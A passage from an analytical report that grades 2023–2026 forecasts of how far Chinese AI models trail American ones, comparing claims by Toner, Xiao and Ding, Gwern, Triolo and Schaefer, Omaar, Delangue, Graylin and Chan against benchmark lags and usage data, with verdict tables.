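| April 2026 | Five fields with hidden tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| April 2026 | Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek V4 Pro (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months |
| June 2026 | CAISI's overall score, GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | About 6 months |
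| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | Estimated ECI, Kimi K3 (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber tests, open-weight models (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber tests, open-weight models (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro (UK AISI) | About 4 months |
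| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 3 months |

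## Published claims that China was far behind

In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* in Foreign Affairs, and people were still disputing it 18 months later. The host of EIG's podcast interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (December 2024) began by asking Ding what the illusion was.

### The Foreign Affairs article

Toner, Xiao and Ding wanted Washington to regulate AI and were answering a lobbying argument against regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned the Senate that regulation might slow American companies so much that China would make faster progress. The three compared the fear of Chinese AI with the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet forces.

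They argued that publicity had hidden how weak Chinese models were. WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2021, impressed journalists because it had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. But it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count, and the researchers had posed some test questions in a way that made it look better. When Baidu launched Ernie Bot, it showed only prerecorded examples, and early users found that the chatbot struggled with basic maths and translation.

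The authors compared China to a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who slows down when they do, because Chinese teams relied on reproducing foreign research. The comparison doesn't fit well with an estimate that China was two or three years behind, since a rider has to stay close to benefit from a slipstream.

They counted regulation as an obstacle, alongside chips and censorship. Rules in force since January 2023 required providers to "dispel rumors" that their products had spread, and a draft from April would have made developers verify the truth of their training data. Within months, the Chinese government removed part of this obstacle by relaxing some of the draft's provisions.

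As a forecast, "at least two or three years" was wrong. The longest lag Epoch AI has measured, from GPT-4 to the first Chinese model that surpassed it, is 14 months, ten months short of two years. "Years, not months" was also wrong, since 14 months is much closer to one year than to two. Measurement error doesn't change either conclusion. Epoch's interval for GPT-4 runs from 118.6 to 130.4 points. Even if the true score was at the top of that range, DeepSeek-R1, whose interval starts at 136.9, had passed it by 20 January 2025, just over 22 months after GPT-4's release.

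The estimate is harder to check as a description of June 2023. Epoch's data begin in January 2023, so they can't show a lag of several years at that point. The best available comparison is Ding's own figure of one and a half to two years for Chinese labs to match GPT-3. By that standard, the Chinese researchers the authors consulted were slightly too pessimistic about the catch-up to GPT-3, and Chinese labs caught up faster in the next round.

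The wrong number only slightly weakens the policy argument, which depends on a lead that new safety rules wouldn't wipe out. A lead of 14 months would have supported it almost as well as one of two years. How quickly the lead later shrank is a bigger problem for the argument, because a lead of a few months leaves much less room for delay.

They did better with a more cautious claim, that dependence on foreign research could make it hard for Chinese companies to take a leading role. No Chinese model led the ECI up to December 2025, and none of the broad estimates from 2026 puts one ahead. That doesn't prove that this dependence was the cause, since a shortage of chips would produce the same result.

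### The diffusion deficit

Ding (2023) also made an argument that doesn't depend on how good Chinese models are. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his September testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, he distinguished innovation capacity, the ability to produce new breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through an economy. He called it a diffusion deficit when a country invents well but spreads its inventions poorly. His main example was the Soviet Union, which by 1970 spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country but could not get the results into ordinary factories.

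To measure China's deficit, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking by a United Nations agency, into those that reflect innovation and those that reflect diffusion. China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, against America's 26.9. He also found that 159 American universities, but only 29 Chinese ones, employed at least one researcher who had published in a leading AI conference. In his view, these counts showed how many universities could train ordinary AI engineers, who matter more for diffusion than star scientists do.

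The same testimony also included a forecast that America's lead in AI capabilities "should endure". The lead has endured, but even a lead of a few weeks would make that forecast correct.

In his 2024 essay *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding applied the argument to language models. He conceded that some Chinese models beat their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks, but cited a Chinese technology outlet's report that many companies did not really use large models, partly because the models did poorly on specific industrial tasks and were expensive to adapt. He blamed censorship, slow adoption of cloud computing, and a shortage of skilled people that a Chinese ministry put at five million. He added that the gap was not unique to China, since only 7% of Americans in an April 2024 survey used ChatGPT every day.

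Much of Ding's evidence was old. He used a 2017 report to rank China 83rd in access to information technology, 67 places behind the United States. He used 2018 figures for cloud adoption, which put it at over 85% of American firms and less than half that share of Chinese firms. Data from 2025 and 2026 make a better test, but they are highly inconsistent.

Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymised data on its own products. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Microsoft's November 2025 estimates that 15.4% of working-age people in China and 26.3% in the United States use AI. The Wire China gives a Microsoft figure of 16.3% for China in 2025, and Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives 28.3% for the United States in the second half of 2025.

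The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet use, gets far higher numbers. According to China Innovation Watch, CNNIC counted 602 million people who had used generative AI in the six months to December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, up from 249 million a year earlier. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that the total had passed 700 million, more than half the population, by the end of June 2026.

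CSIS calculates that Microsoft's percentage amounts to 150 million Chinese users, a quarter of CNNIC's count for December. Growth can't explain this fourfold difference, because CNNIC's count rose only 2.4-fold in all of 2025. Microsoft probably misses many people who use Chinese apps on their phones. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that the company's coverage is limited in parts of China. But The Wire China points out that Chinese internet companies build AI into apps that people already use, which can inflate the apparent number of users.

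Despite this, both kinds of measure put China behind the United States per person in late 2025. The nearest American equivalent to CNNIC's survey, by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that 54.6% of working-age adults used generative AI. This comparison slightly favors the United States because CNNIC divides by the whole population, including children and pensioners. Chinese use had grown by 25 percentage points in a year and American use by about ten. But the Chinese share rose by only about seven points in the first half of 2026, which suggests that the United States was probably still ahead that summer.

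Microsoft's ranking also shows a problem with the concept of a diffusion deficit. If the term means being much better at inventing a technology than at using it, the United States has one too. American companies build the leading models, yet the country came only 21st in AI use in early 2026, with 31.3%, while the United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%. America had already ranked 15 places lower for diffusion than for innovation in Ding's own averages, though China's drop was more than twice as large.

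Ding's theory is about productivity, so how companies use AI matters more than how many people use chatbots. The evidence on company use is more limited. CSIS cites a McKinsey survey in which the share of organisations in Greater China that use AI rose from 19% to 56%. 郑 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布*, an account of CNNIC's findings in Chinese state media, reports that more than 30% of larger manufacturers use AI. Zhu (2026), in *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, found that AI was moving into core production but that progress was still at an early stage, limited mainly by data and engineering. None of these sources measures how much more a factory produces because of AI.

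Others expect diffusion to be China's strength. Harvard D3 describes a system in which officials quickly turn central targets into local mandates. The city of Liuzhou, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to get its robots into local car factories. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), written for the US-China commission that Garrison Lovely had criticised, argued that free models and low prices create a loop in which wide adoption improves the models, which leads to more adoption. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called applications the area where China was "most likely to dominate". The post agrees with Ding that fear of China is a bad reason to neglect AI safety, but its forecast is nearly the opposite of Ding's.

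The diffusion claim is partly right. China used AI less than the United States through 2025, but the gap was shrinking, and several of the figures Ding relied on predate language models. His larger conclusion, that weak diffusion will limit China's economic rise, is still open. He told EIG that a general-purpose technology such as AI takes several decades to have a significant effect, so two years of adoption data can neither confirm nor refute it. A strong Chinese model can't settle the question either, and Ding restated the theory to Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, two months after R1 appeared.

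In January 2026, Guo and Xu, scholars at the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, made a harsher version of the argument in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*. Ding treats the deficit as something China could reduce, for instance by reforming its education system, but Guo and Xu think Communist Party rule makes an AI industrial revolution impossible. In their view, such a revolution takes a long series of innovations, which companies will produce only if customers keep buying. They argue that the Chinese state holds down household incomes, which leaves the country with weak demand, falling prices and unemployment that automation can't cure. They add that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, and that China "could fall permanently behind" if countries stop sharing their breakthroughs.

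Their historical claims are weaker than they suggest. They write that no industrial revolution has ever emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism, and that deflation is incompatible with one. But imperial Germany, which was hardly a democracy, was among the leaders of the second industrial revolution, and American prices fell for much of that period.

Developments since January also count against their claim that China was far behind. By 郑's figures, investors put about 250 billion yuan into Chinese AI in the first half of 2026, 182% of the total for all of 2025, and by December the best Chinese model was about three months behind on one broad index. Their point about revenue is better supported. Chinese companies often charge very little for their models or give them away, while OpenAI was already taking in $12 billion. Eleven months is too short a time to judge a prediction about an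 industrial revolution.

### Fast followers and the missing race

In late 2024 some critics of the race narrative described China as a fast follower, one that lets others take the risks of invention and then quickly copies what works. Gwern Branwen's comment on Lovely's article became the best-known version after Larks (2024) reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum that November under the title *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*.

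Gwern's comment makes claims about both ability and motive, but only those about ability can be tested against models. He wrote that Chinese science was capable of "extremely high quality world-class followup", and that if anything important happened elsewhere, China could "just catch up a few years later". As for motive, he wrote that the Chinese leadership had no interest in an AI arms race and that nobody there would take the risk of spending a billion dollars on a single training run.

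China did catch up with important developments, but within months. In the first big test, which came almost immediately, R1 matched OpenAI's new reasoning models within about one to four months. No general estimate of the lag since then is close to "a few years". Gwern's claim was partly right because China was behind, but he greatly overestimated the lag.

Gwern published a version of the comment on his own website as *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, which repeats his estimate that the United States would reach AGI a year or two before China. The estimate can't be judged yet, because there is no agreed date on which anyone reached AGI. If the lag at AGI resembles the lags of 2025 and 2026, even one year will be an overestimate.

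Gwern attributed much of the comment to Steve Hsu, but Hsu had been more bullish about China. A reader, 1a3orn, called Gwern's summary "somewhat lossy" and posted the transcript. In it, Hsu reported a "quiet confidence" among the people he met that China would get its AI training done and was "not going to fall way behind". Gwern had described this confidence as apathy. In the transcript, Hsu also described national plans to build data centres and make the chips for them. He later added that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier of AI.

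Hsu's forecast was right and deserves a separate entry. He also said China might not fully catch up, which fits the record so far. Anyone who read only Gwern's version would have expected a longer lag than Hsu did.

Lovely's own article in Obsolete is about intent and makes almost no claim about capability. He came closest to a testable claim when discussing China's 2017 plan, which set a target of one trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030. He took the target as a sign of "normal industrial growth ambitions" rather than a bid for world dominance. According to Zhu, a Chinese government institute expected the core AI industry to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, so the industry probably passed the target five years early. The target was therefore a poor guide to how far Chinese companies would go, though this doesn't show whether China's leaders want AGI.

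Lovely used the missile gap as a parallel, as Toner, Xiao and Ding had. The story is a good warning against overestimating a rival's present strength, but it doesn't help in judging how fast the rival will improve, which is what the forecasts about Chinese AI got wrong.

A strong Chinese model doesn't by itself refute the claim that China is a fast follower, since a fast follower stays close behind, and no Chinese model has led the ECI. But the claim fits a lag of one month as well as a lag of 14 months, and only a lasting Chinese lead or a collapse in Chinese progress would contradict it. The same defence doesn't work for "years, not months", because that claim ruled out the short lags that followed.

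### Ceilings named in 2024

On 19 December 2024, about a week before DeepSeek released V3, Ding told EIG that China was "still very much a fast follower" in AI. He said he felt "pretty confident" that the United States was "very well positioned to win the AI race in the long term". The first statement was right, but he gave no date for the second, which remains unresolved. Ding himself described forecasters in this area as monkeys throwing darts at a wall.

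Ding had already softened his 2023 position. He spoke of the large gap in the past tense and said that China was getting "pretty close" to the United States on many measures of innovation, including benchmarks for language models. By the eve of DeepSeek's success, "years, not months" was about a year out of date as a description of his view.

He also said that one reason for the gap he had seen in 2023, a shortage of good Chinese-language text, now mattered a little less because Chinese labs trained on English as well. He still agreed that chip restrictions, regulation and censorship were slowing Chinese AI down. That is a weaker claim than saying they limit how far it can go, because Chinese AI could advance slowly and still reach the top.

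China's lag in AI chips was real and persistent. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Chinese practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. But Chinese frontier developers largely trained their models on advanced Nvidia-class hardware accessed through partners abroad. Forecasters who correctly judged China's chips could therefore still misjudge its models by assuming that the models would have to run on those chips.

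Censorship turned out to be a weaker obstacle. In a 2024 essay, Ding warned that the government's approach to controlling AI "may hinder" AI's spread through the economy. By early 2026 China's internet regulator had recorded over 1,177 registrations of generative AI services, according to Harvard D3. In CNNIC's 2026 survey, 76% of users said they asked AI to answer questions, the use censors should find hardest to control. Chinese chatbots still avoid forbidden subjects, and the cost of compliance may have kept some products off the market, but the available services are evidently still useful for most people's purposes.

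In 2024, funding came up mainly in Gwern's remark about billion-dollar training runs, and Guo and Xu later listed a lack of funding among China's handicaps. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the index put private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out state money and what companies such as Alibaba spend from their own revenue, so the true ratio is smaller than 23 to one. Chinese developers stayed within months of the leaders on a far smaller budget, though it may well have kept them from going ahead.

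### Verdicts

In the table, "open" means it is too early to judge the claim. The rows from 2023 are a baseline and don't count towards the record since 2024. Most of the specialist claims from 2024 are Ding's, so the verdicts are better evidence about him than about China specialists in general.

| Claim | Date | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese LLMs are "at least two or three years" behind (Chinese researchers, cited by Toner, Xiao and Ding) | June 2023 | Level, read as a forecast | Wrong: 14 months at most |
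| Chinese LLMs trail by "years, not months" (Toner, Xiao and Ding) | June 2023, repeated by Ding in September | Level, read as a forecast | Wrong |
| Reliance on foreign research could keep Chinese companies from leading (Toner, Xiao and Ding) | June 2023 | Ceiling | Right so far, cause unproven |
| The US lead "should endure" (Ding) | September 2023 | Trend | Right so far |
| China is much weaker at spreading AI than at inventing it (Ding) | 2024 | Level | Partly right: behind in use through 2025, but gaining |
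| Information controls may hinder the spread of AI in China (Ding) | 2024 | Ceiling | Wrong for personal use, open for industry |
| China will not "fall way behind" (Hsu, reporting his contacts' view) | 2024 | Trend | Right |
| China can catch up "a few years later" (Gwern) | November 2024 | Trend | Partly right: it caught up within months |
| The US will reach AGI one or two years before China (Gwern) | November 2024 | Trend | Open |
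| There is no evidence in the commission's report that China is racing to AGI (Lovely) | November 2024 | Intent | No capability claim to score |
| China is "still very much a fast follower" (Ding) | December 2024 | Level | Right |
| The US is well placed to win in the long term (Ding) | December 2024 | Trend | Open |
| China "could fall permanently behind" (Guo and Xu) | January 2026 | Ceiling | Open, with no sign of it by December 2026 |
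| China's institutions and weak demand rule out an AI industrial revolution (Guo and Xu) | January 2026 | Ceiling | Open |

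## Published warnings that China was underestimated

Before DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of 2024, several authors had published evidence that Chinese AI was much closer to the American frontier than "years, not months" implied. Only some made forecasts; the others reported test results or drew attention to a promising company.

### A forecast with a deadline

The clearest forecast came from two consultants, Paul Triolo of Albright Stonebridge and Kendra Schaefer of the Beijing-based firm Trivium China. On 27 June 2024, they wrote in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* that over the "next six to nine months" Chinese models would improve on benchmarks and "compare more favorably" with those of OpenAI and the other leading companies.

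Higher scores were almost certain because models everywhere were improving, but the gap with the leaders might not have narrowed. When the sixth month ended in late December, V3 was still 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. R1 came out about three weeks later, one to four months behind on the ECI, which made the forecast right with two months to spare. But Triolo and Schaefer didn't say how much the gap would narrow, so a much smaller improvement would also have counted.

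They were more optimistic than some prominent people in China. They quoted Joe Tsai, Alibaba's co-founder, who said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were two years behind. The lag on the ECI was then about 13 months. They also quoted the media entrepreneur Zhao Hejuan, who feared that the release of GPT-5 could leave China as much as ten years behind. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and eight months later DeepSeek V4 was close to it by CAISI's measure.

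Triolo and Schaefer also expected stockpiled Nvidia chips and some Chinese ones to be enough for training most models over the next 12 to 18 months, which turned out to be right. They thought "leveraging open-source tools" was probably the only way for Chinese companies to stay competitive, so a lot would depend on whether Meta, Google and the French company Mistral kept releasing strong open models. This was wrong, at least about models. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one by December 2026, so Chinese companies had no better foreign open model to build on.

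Their list of leading start-ups included Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot, 01.AI, StepFun and ModelBest, but not DeepSeek, the company that made their main forecast come true. They also attributed that spring's price war among Chinese developers to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, although DeepSeek had started it.

### "Only a matter of time"

Two months later, on 26 August, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published a bolder claim. In *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, Omaar (2024) wrote that China's drive and investment suggested it was "only a matter of time" before it caught up with or even passed the United States.

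Omaar gave no date, so the claim could still come true and can't be proved wrong. It should be rated "open", for consistency with the verdict on Jeffrey Ding's undated confidence that America would win in the long term. Omaar was right that China was "rapidly closing the performance gap" in August 2024, as its lag on the ECI shrank between May 2024 and January 2025.

Omaar interviewed experts on the Chinese industry, studied two companies closely and compared national statistics. Many of the statistics favored the United States. American AI companies attracted about $605 billion of investment over a decade, compared with $86 billion for Chinese companies. The United States produced 61 notable machine learning models in 2023, and China produced 15. Omaar acknowledged that American models "currently outperform" Chinese ones.

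The figures on talent supported the warning better. China produced 10% of the most elite AI researchers in 2019 and 26% in 2022, while the American share fell from 35% to 28%. A growing share of top researchers also worked in China. These causes act slowly, which may be why Omaar inferred the direction of change from them but not its timing.

Omaar also noted that 17 of 20 Chinese language models had been built with Nvidia chips, a figure Toner, Xiao and Ding had used a year earlier. They had treated this dependence as a weakness that would hold China back. Omaar accepted the dependence but expected Chinese companies to get around it with existing stocks, rented computing power and domestic chips. They disagreed about how well companies adapt to a shortage, which the figure doesn't measure.

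### What SuperCLUE measured

Omaar's main evidence that the models themselves were improving came from SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language benchmark. It grew out of CLUE, a set of language tests established in 2019. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), researchers at the CLUE organisation and Westlake University, argued in *SuperCLUE* that multiple-choice tests, which most benchmarks used, showed too little about how well a model would serve real users.

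SuperCLUE tests language understanding, coding, logic, calculation, role-play and safety, and gives each model an overall score out of 100. Its team calls itself an independent third-party evaluator.

In April 2024 the best American model scored 79 and the best Chinese models 73. *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*, in Ding's ChinAI newsletter of translations, reported "still a significant gap" at that point. By June the scores were 81 and 77. The South China Morning Post reported that five Chinese models had beaten GPT-4 Turbo, though none led it by more than two points in Omaar's table.

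The gap narrowed from six points to four, but this is weaker evidence that China was catching up than it seems. The same version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 77 in April and 75 in June, and the original GPT-4 also lost two points, so the questions or the marking had probably changed. A harder test should lower the scores of both countries' models, so the gap may really have shrunk, but the two-point narrowing is no larger than the change in a single model's score between editions.

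The October report covered a longer period. ChinAI's *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones* relayed its finding that the gap between the top Chinese and foreign models had fallen from 30.12% in May 2023 to 1.29% in August 2024. The gap widened again to about 8% after OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, in September. At the average rate of the previous 15 months, the last 1.29 points would have disappeared in about three weeks, so extending the trend in August would have led to a forecast of parity in September.

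The gap between OpenAI's and Chinese models also varied widely by task. The Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* reports scores of 77.10 for OpenAI's best model and 76.96 for the best Chinese models in humanities and general knowledge. On SuperCLUE's hard tasks, such as reasoning through a problem with several constraints, o1-preview scored 64.89 and the best Chinese model 51.09.

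A Chinese-language benchmark may make Chinese models look more capable than they are. Chinese developers have more reason than foreign ones to collect good Chinese text and to tune their models for Chinese users, who also ask about subjects Chinese companies know best. For example, the Jamestown Foundation noted that one of SenseTime's models was good at describing the patterns in traditional embroidery. Chinese companies also advertise their places in Chinese rankings, which gives them an incentive to prepare for those tests.

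Language can't be the whole explanation, because Western models were clearly ahead on difficult reasoning even in Chinese. The choice of tasks probably mattered more. When the best models all do well on a test, scores at the top rise slowly, and a gap of one or two points can represent many months of progress. That would explain why SuperCLUE showed a gap of 1.29% in August 2024 while the best open-weight model was still 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index in December.

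Ding, who co-wrote "years, not months", reported the narrowing gap and the setback after o1 in his newsletter, and noted that the tasks were in Chinese. He made no forecast, but his account was more useful than a headline about China catching up.

### People who noticed DeepSeek early

In November 2024, ChinaTalk published *Deepseek*, a translation of an interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr had published in July. In its introduction, ChinaTalk called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch".

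ChinaTalk had good technical reasons for its warning. DeepSeek had redesigned the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, so that it needed only 5% to 13% of the usual memory. This helped DeepSeek offer its V2 model for about one-seventieth the price of GPT-4 Turbo, which set off the price war. A preview of R1 had also just beaten o1-preview on several reasoning tests.

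Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power, twice as much because their model design and training were weaker and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. DeepSeek was trying to close those gaps. Liang said the problem was bans on advanced chips, and had never been money.

He did make one general prediction, that OpenAI's secrecy wouldn't stop others from catching up. He repeated the common estimate that the lead was "one or two years" but said the real gap was between originality and imitation. He said China would always be a follower if that didn't change, which was a conditional claim rather than a forecast, and DeepSeek was trying to change it.

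The interview also shows that the rule about copying exact words can be hard to follow. It quotes Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that DeepSeek had hired "unfathomable geniuses", and later that it had hired "inscrutable wizards". Both phrases are English translations of Chinese translations of the same English remark. The interview also credits Clark with predicting that Chinese models would become as formidable as Chinese drones and electric cars. That was a good prediction, but its wording is too uncertain to score.

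Like ChinaTalk, Ding drew attention to DeepSeek that autumn, writing that it had "really impressed lately". Angelo Calvello concluded in an opinion piece for Institutional Investor that R1 shouldn't have surprised anyone. He listed others who had noticed the company, including a Bloomberg writer who praised its coding model in mid-2024 and an American AI scientist who told the Financial Times that its design was "very unique".

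That conclusion goes too far. None of the people on the list said how close Chinese models would be to American ones six months later, and Calvello compiled the list after everyone knew which company mattered. A similar search could have found praise for many start-ups that never became famous.

Analysts deserve credit for noticing a strong company early, but judging their skill at it requires knowing how many companies they recommended and how those companies did. ChinaTalk singled out DeepSeek, which within two months had become the most discussed AI company in the world. Omaar's two case studies were of Zhipu and Moonshot, and Moonshot had the strongest Chinese model at the end of 2026. Picking companies is evidently a separate skill from forecasting the gap, since Triolo and Schaefer were right about the gap but missed DeepSeek, while ChinaTalk picked DeepSeek without forecasting the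 gap.

### Predictions that China would draw level or pass the United States

The stronger warning, that China would become the leader in AI, predates ChatGPT. In September 2018, as Fortune (2018) reported, the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted in his book *AI Superpowers* that China would overtake the United States in AI within a decade. His forecast belongs with the earlier baseline and remains open until September 2028.

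Clément Delangue made a much riskier forecast. He runs Hugging Face, the website where most developers share open-weight models. On 2 December 2024, more than three weeks before DeepSeek released V3, he posted six predictions for 2025 as clem (2024). One was that China would "start to lead the AI race" as a result of leading in open-source AI.

He was right about open models. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) described an open-source race dominated by Chinese models. But he was wrong about the frontier, since no Chinese model led the ECI in 2025. R1 briefly matched the top American model on Arena but didn't pass it.

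In the same post, Delangue graded his own predictions for 2024, so he could choose the measure afterwards. He had forecast that open models would reach the level of the best closed ones, and he marked this correct, citing Alibaba's QwQ "and dozens of others". On the Artificial Analysis index, however, the best open-weight model that month was almost ten months behind the best closed model.

He made a similar prediction on 3 August 2026, saying he "wouldn't be surprised" if Chinese developers began to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027 (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web reported that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, more than any other country's. But downloads measure popularity only among people who want a model they can run themselves, and the strongest American models cannot be downloaded.

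Others came close to declaring parity that summer. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". That was fair on the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 was five to seven weeks behind, but it was probably about five months behind on the ECI.

October was the closest that predictions of parity have come to being right. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) noted that Moonshot's new model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. It was then only three points behind the leader. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. New American releases had reopened the gap, as o1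 had in 2024.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, China looks very unlikely to take the lead by the earlier of Delangue's two dates. It is too early to judge the later one.

Headlines can also attribute a forecast that China will overtake the United States to someone who never made it. In May 2025 the New York Times published an opinion piece by Kyle Chan titled "In the Future, China Will Be Dominant. The U.S. Will Be Irrelevant." The host of the Sinica Podcast, who admired the piece, thought Chan had probably not chosen the title. The piece was about Chinese industrial policy in general. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kyle Chan’s Op-Ed ominously warns* (2025) quotes a passage on Beijing's focus on "achieving dominance in high-tech industries", a claim about intent. The title should not count as Chan's forecast about AI models, and what he told Congress a year later was far more cautious.

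### "Two to three months" or "several months or more"

In spring 2026, two specialists gave different estimates of China's lag in AI. Graylin wrote that the gap, "once estimated at 12-14 months", had narrowed to "roughly two to three months". On 16 April, Chan told a House committee that the best Chinese models lagged by "several months or more" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

Graylin didn't explain how he arrived at the figure, and his evidence was mostly about popularity and price. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. The Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year were "within a few percent" of the American leaders and cost about a tenth as much. But a low price can make a model the most used even if it isn't the most capable, and converting a few percent on a benchmark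 into months requires knowing how fast the leaders' scores were rising.

The Artificial Analysis index does support the estimate, with lags of 2.2 months in April and 3.4 in June.

Other measures support Chan. The ECI, CAISI's tests, Epoch AI's averages for open-weight models and the Mozilla estimate reported by Tom's Hardware all gave lags of four to eight months. Chan's reasons also bear more directly on capability. He cited an American lead in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks, and China's shortage of computing power. However, the chart beside this passage came from Artificial Analysis, the source most favourable to Graylin.

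Graylin's account of the trend may combine two measures. His starting point of 12 to 14 months is close to the longest lag on the ECI, while his end point is close to the Artificial Analysis result. The lag on the ECI fell from 14 months in May 2024 to about five in April 2026, and the lag on Artificial Analysis fell from 9.8 months to 2.2. The gap narrowed a lot on both measures, but neither shows a fall from 14 months to two.

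An estimate that doesn't name a skill counts as right only if it holds on the ECI and one other broad measure. Chan's estimate meets that standard, but Graylin's holds only on Artificial Analysis, so it is partly right. However, Chan took much less risk of being wrong than Graylin, who gave a narrow range. Chan's "several months or more" has no upper limit, so it would have been just as right if the lag had been a year. Graylin's estimate also looked better later in the year, when Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

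The two men's views on China differ less than their numbers do. Both think Chinese companies and officials care more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI first, and both doubt that chip controls can stop Chinese progress. A difference of a few months would change little in either argument.

### Were the warners bound to be right once?

The 2024 warnings deserve no credit if they only repeated a warning of Chinese strength made every year, because such a warning will be right in any year when China does well.

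The objection is weaker because the gap did not narrow steadily. If it had, someone who always warned that China was catching up would always have been right. But the lag on the ECI grew again after R1, so a forecast of further narrowing made in January 2025 would have been wrong for the rest of that year. Triolo and Schaefer named a nine-month period in which their forecast proved right. It could have been wrong, although one success doesn't prove skill.

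They also don't have a habit of warning about Chinese progress. Much of their survey is about obstacles, including scarce chips, weak revenue and nervous investors. Ding was better known for arguing that Americans overestimated China, which makes his evidence of Chinese progress more persuasive than evidence from someone who reports it every year.

The objection does apply to forecasts without a deadline, like Omaar's, and to forecasts that someone renews when the deadline passes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that China will take the lead in 2025, repeats the forecast for 2026 and 2027, and China takes the lead in 2027. The three Brier scores are 0.81, 0.81 and 0.01. Their average is 0.54, more than twice as bad as the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. If Delangue turns out to be right about 2027, the record should still include his miss for 2025.

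### Verdicts

Lee's forecast is part of the baseline and doesn't count towards the record since 2024. The table includes ChinAI and ChinaTalk because people often cite them as predictions.

| Claim | Date | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will overtake the US in AI within a decade (Lee) | September 2018 | Trend | Open until September 2028 |
| Chinese models will "compare more favorably" with the leaders within six to nine months (Triolo and Schaefer) | June 2024 | Trend | Right |
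| China will have enough chips to train most models for 12 to 18 months (Triolo and Schaefer) | June 2024 | Trend | Right |
| Chinese companies will probably need open-source tools to stay competitive (Triolo and Schaefer) | June 2024 | Ceiling | Wrong, if it means foreign open models |
| China is "rapidly closing the performance gap" (Omaar) | August 2024 | Trend | Right when published |
| It is "only a matter of time" before China catches up or passes the US (Omaar) | August 2024 | Trend | Open, with no deadline |
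| The gap on Chinese-language tasks fell to 1.29%, then rose to about 8% (ChinAI, translating SuperCLUE) | Autumn 2024 | Level | Reported result, no forecast |
| DeepSeek is "the Chinese AI lab to watch" (ChinaTalk) | November 2024 | None of the four | Right about the company, no forecast of the gap |
| China will "start to lead the AI race" in 2025 (Delangue) | December 2024 | Trend | Wrong at the frontier, though right about open models |
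| The gap is "roughly two to three months" (Graylin) | Spring 2026 | Level | Partly right: holds on Artificial Analysis only |
| The gap is "several months or more" (Chan) | April 2026 | Level | Right, but loosely worded |
| Kimi K3 could cut the gap to "weeks" (analysts cited by Shen) | July 2026 | Level | Partly right: holds on Artificial Analysis only |
| China may dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027 (Delangue) | August 2026 | Trend | Open, with no Chinese lead by early December 2026 |

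## DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a test of both views

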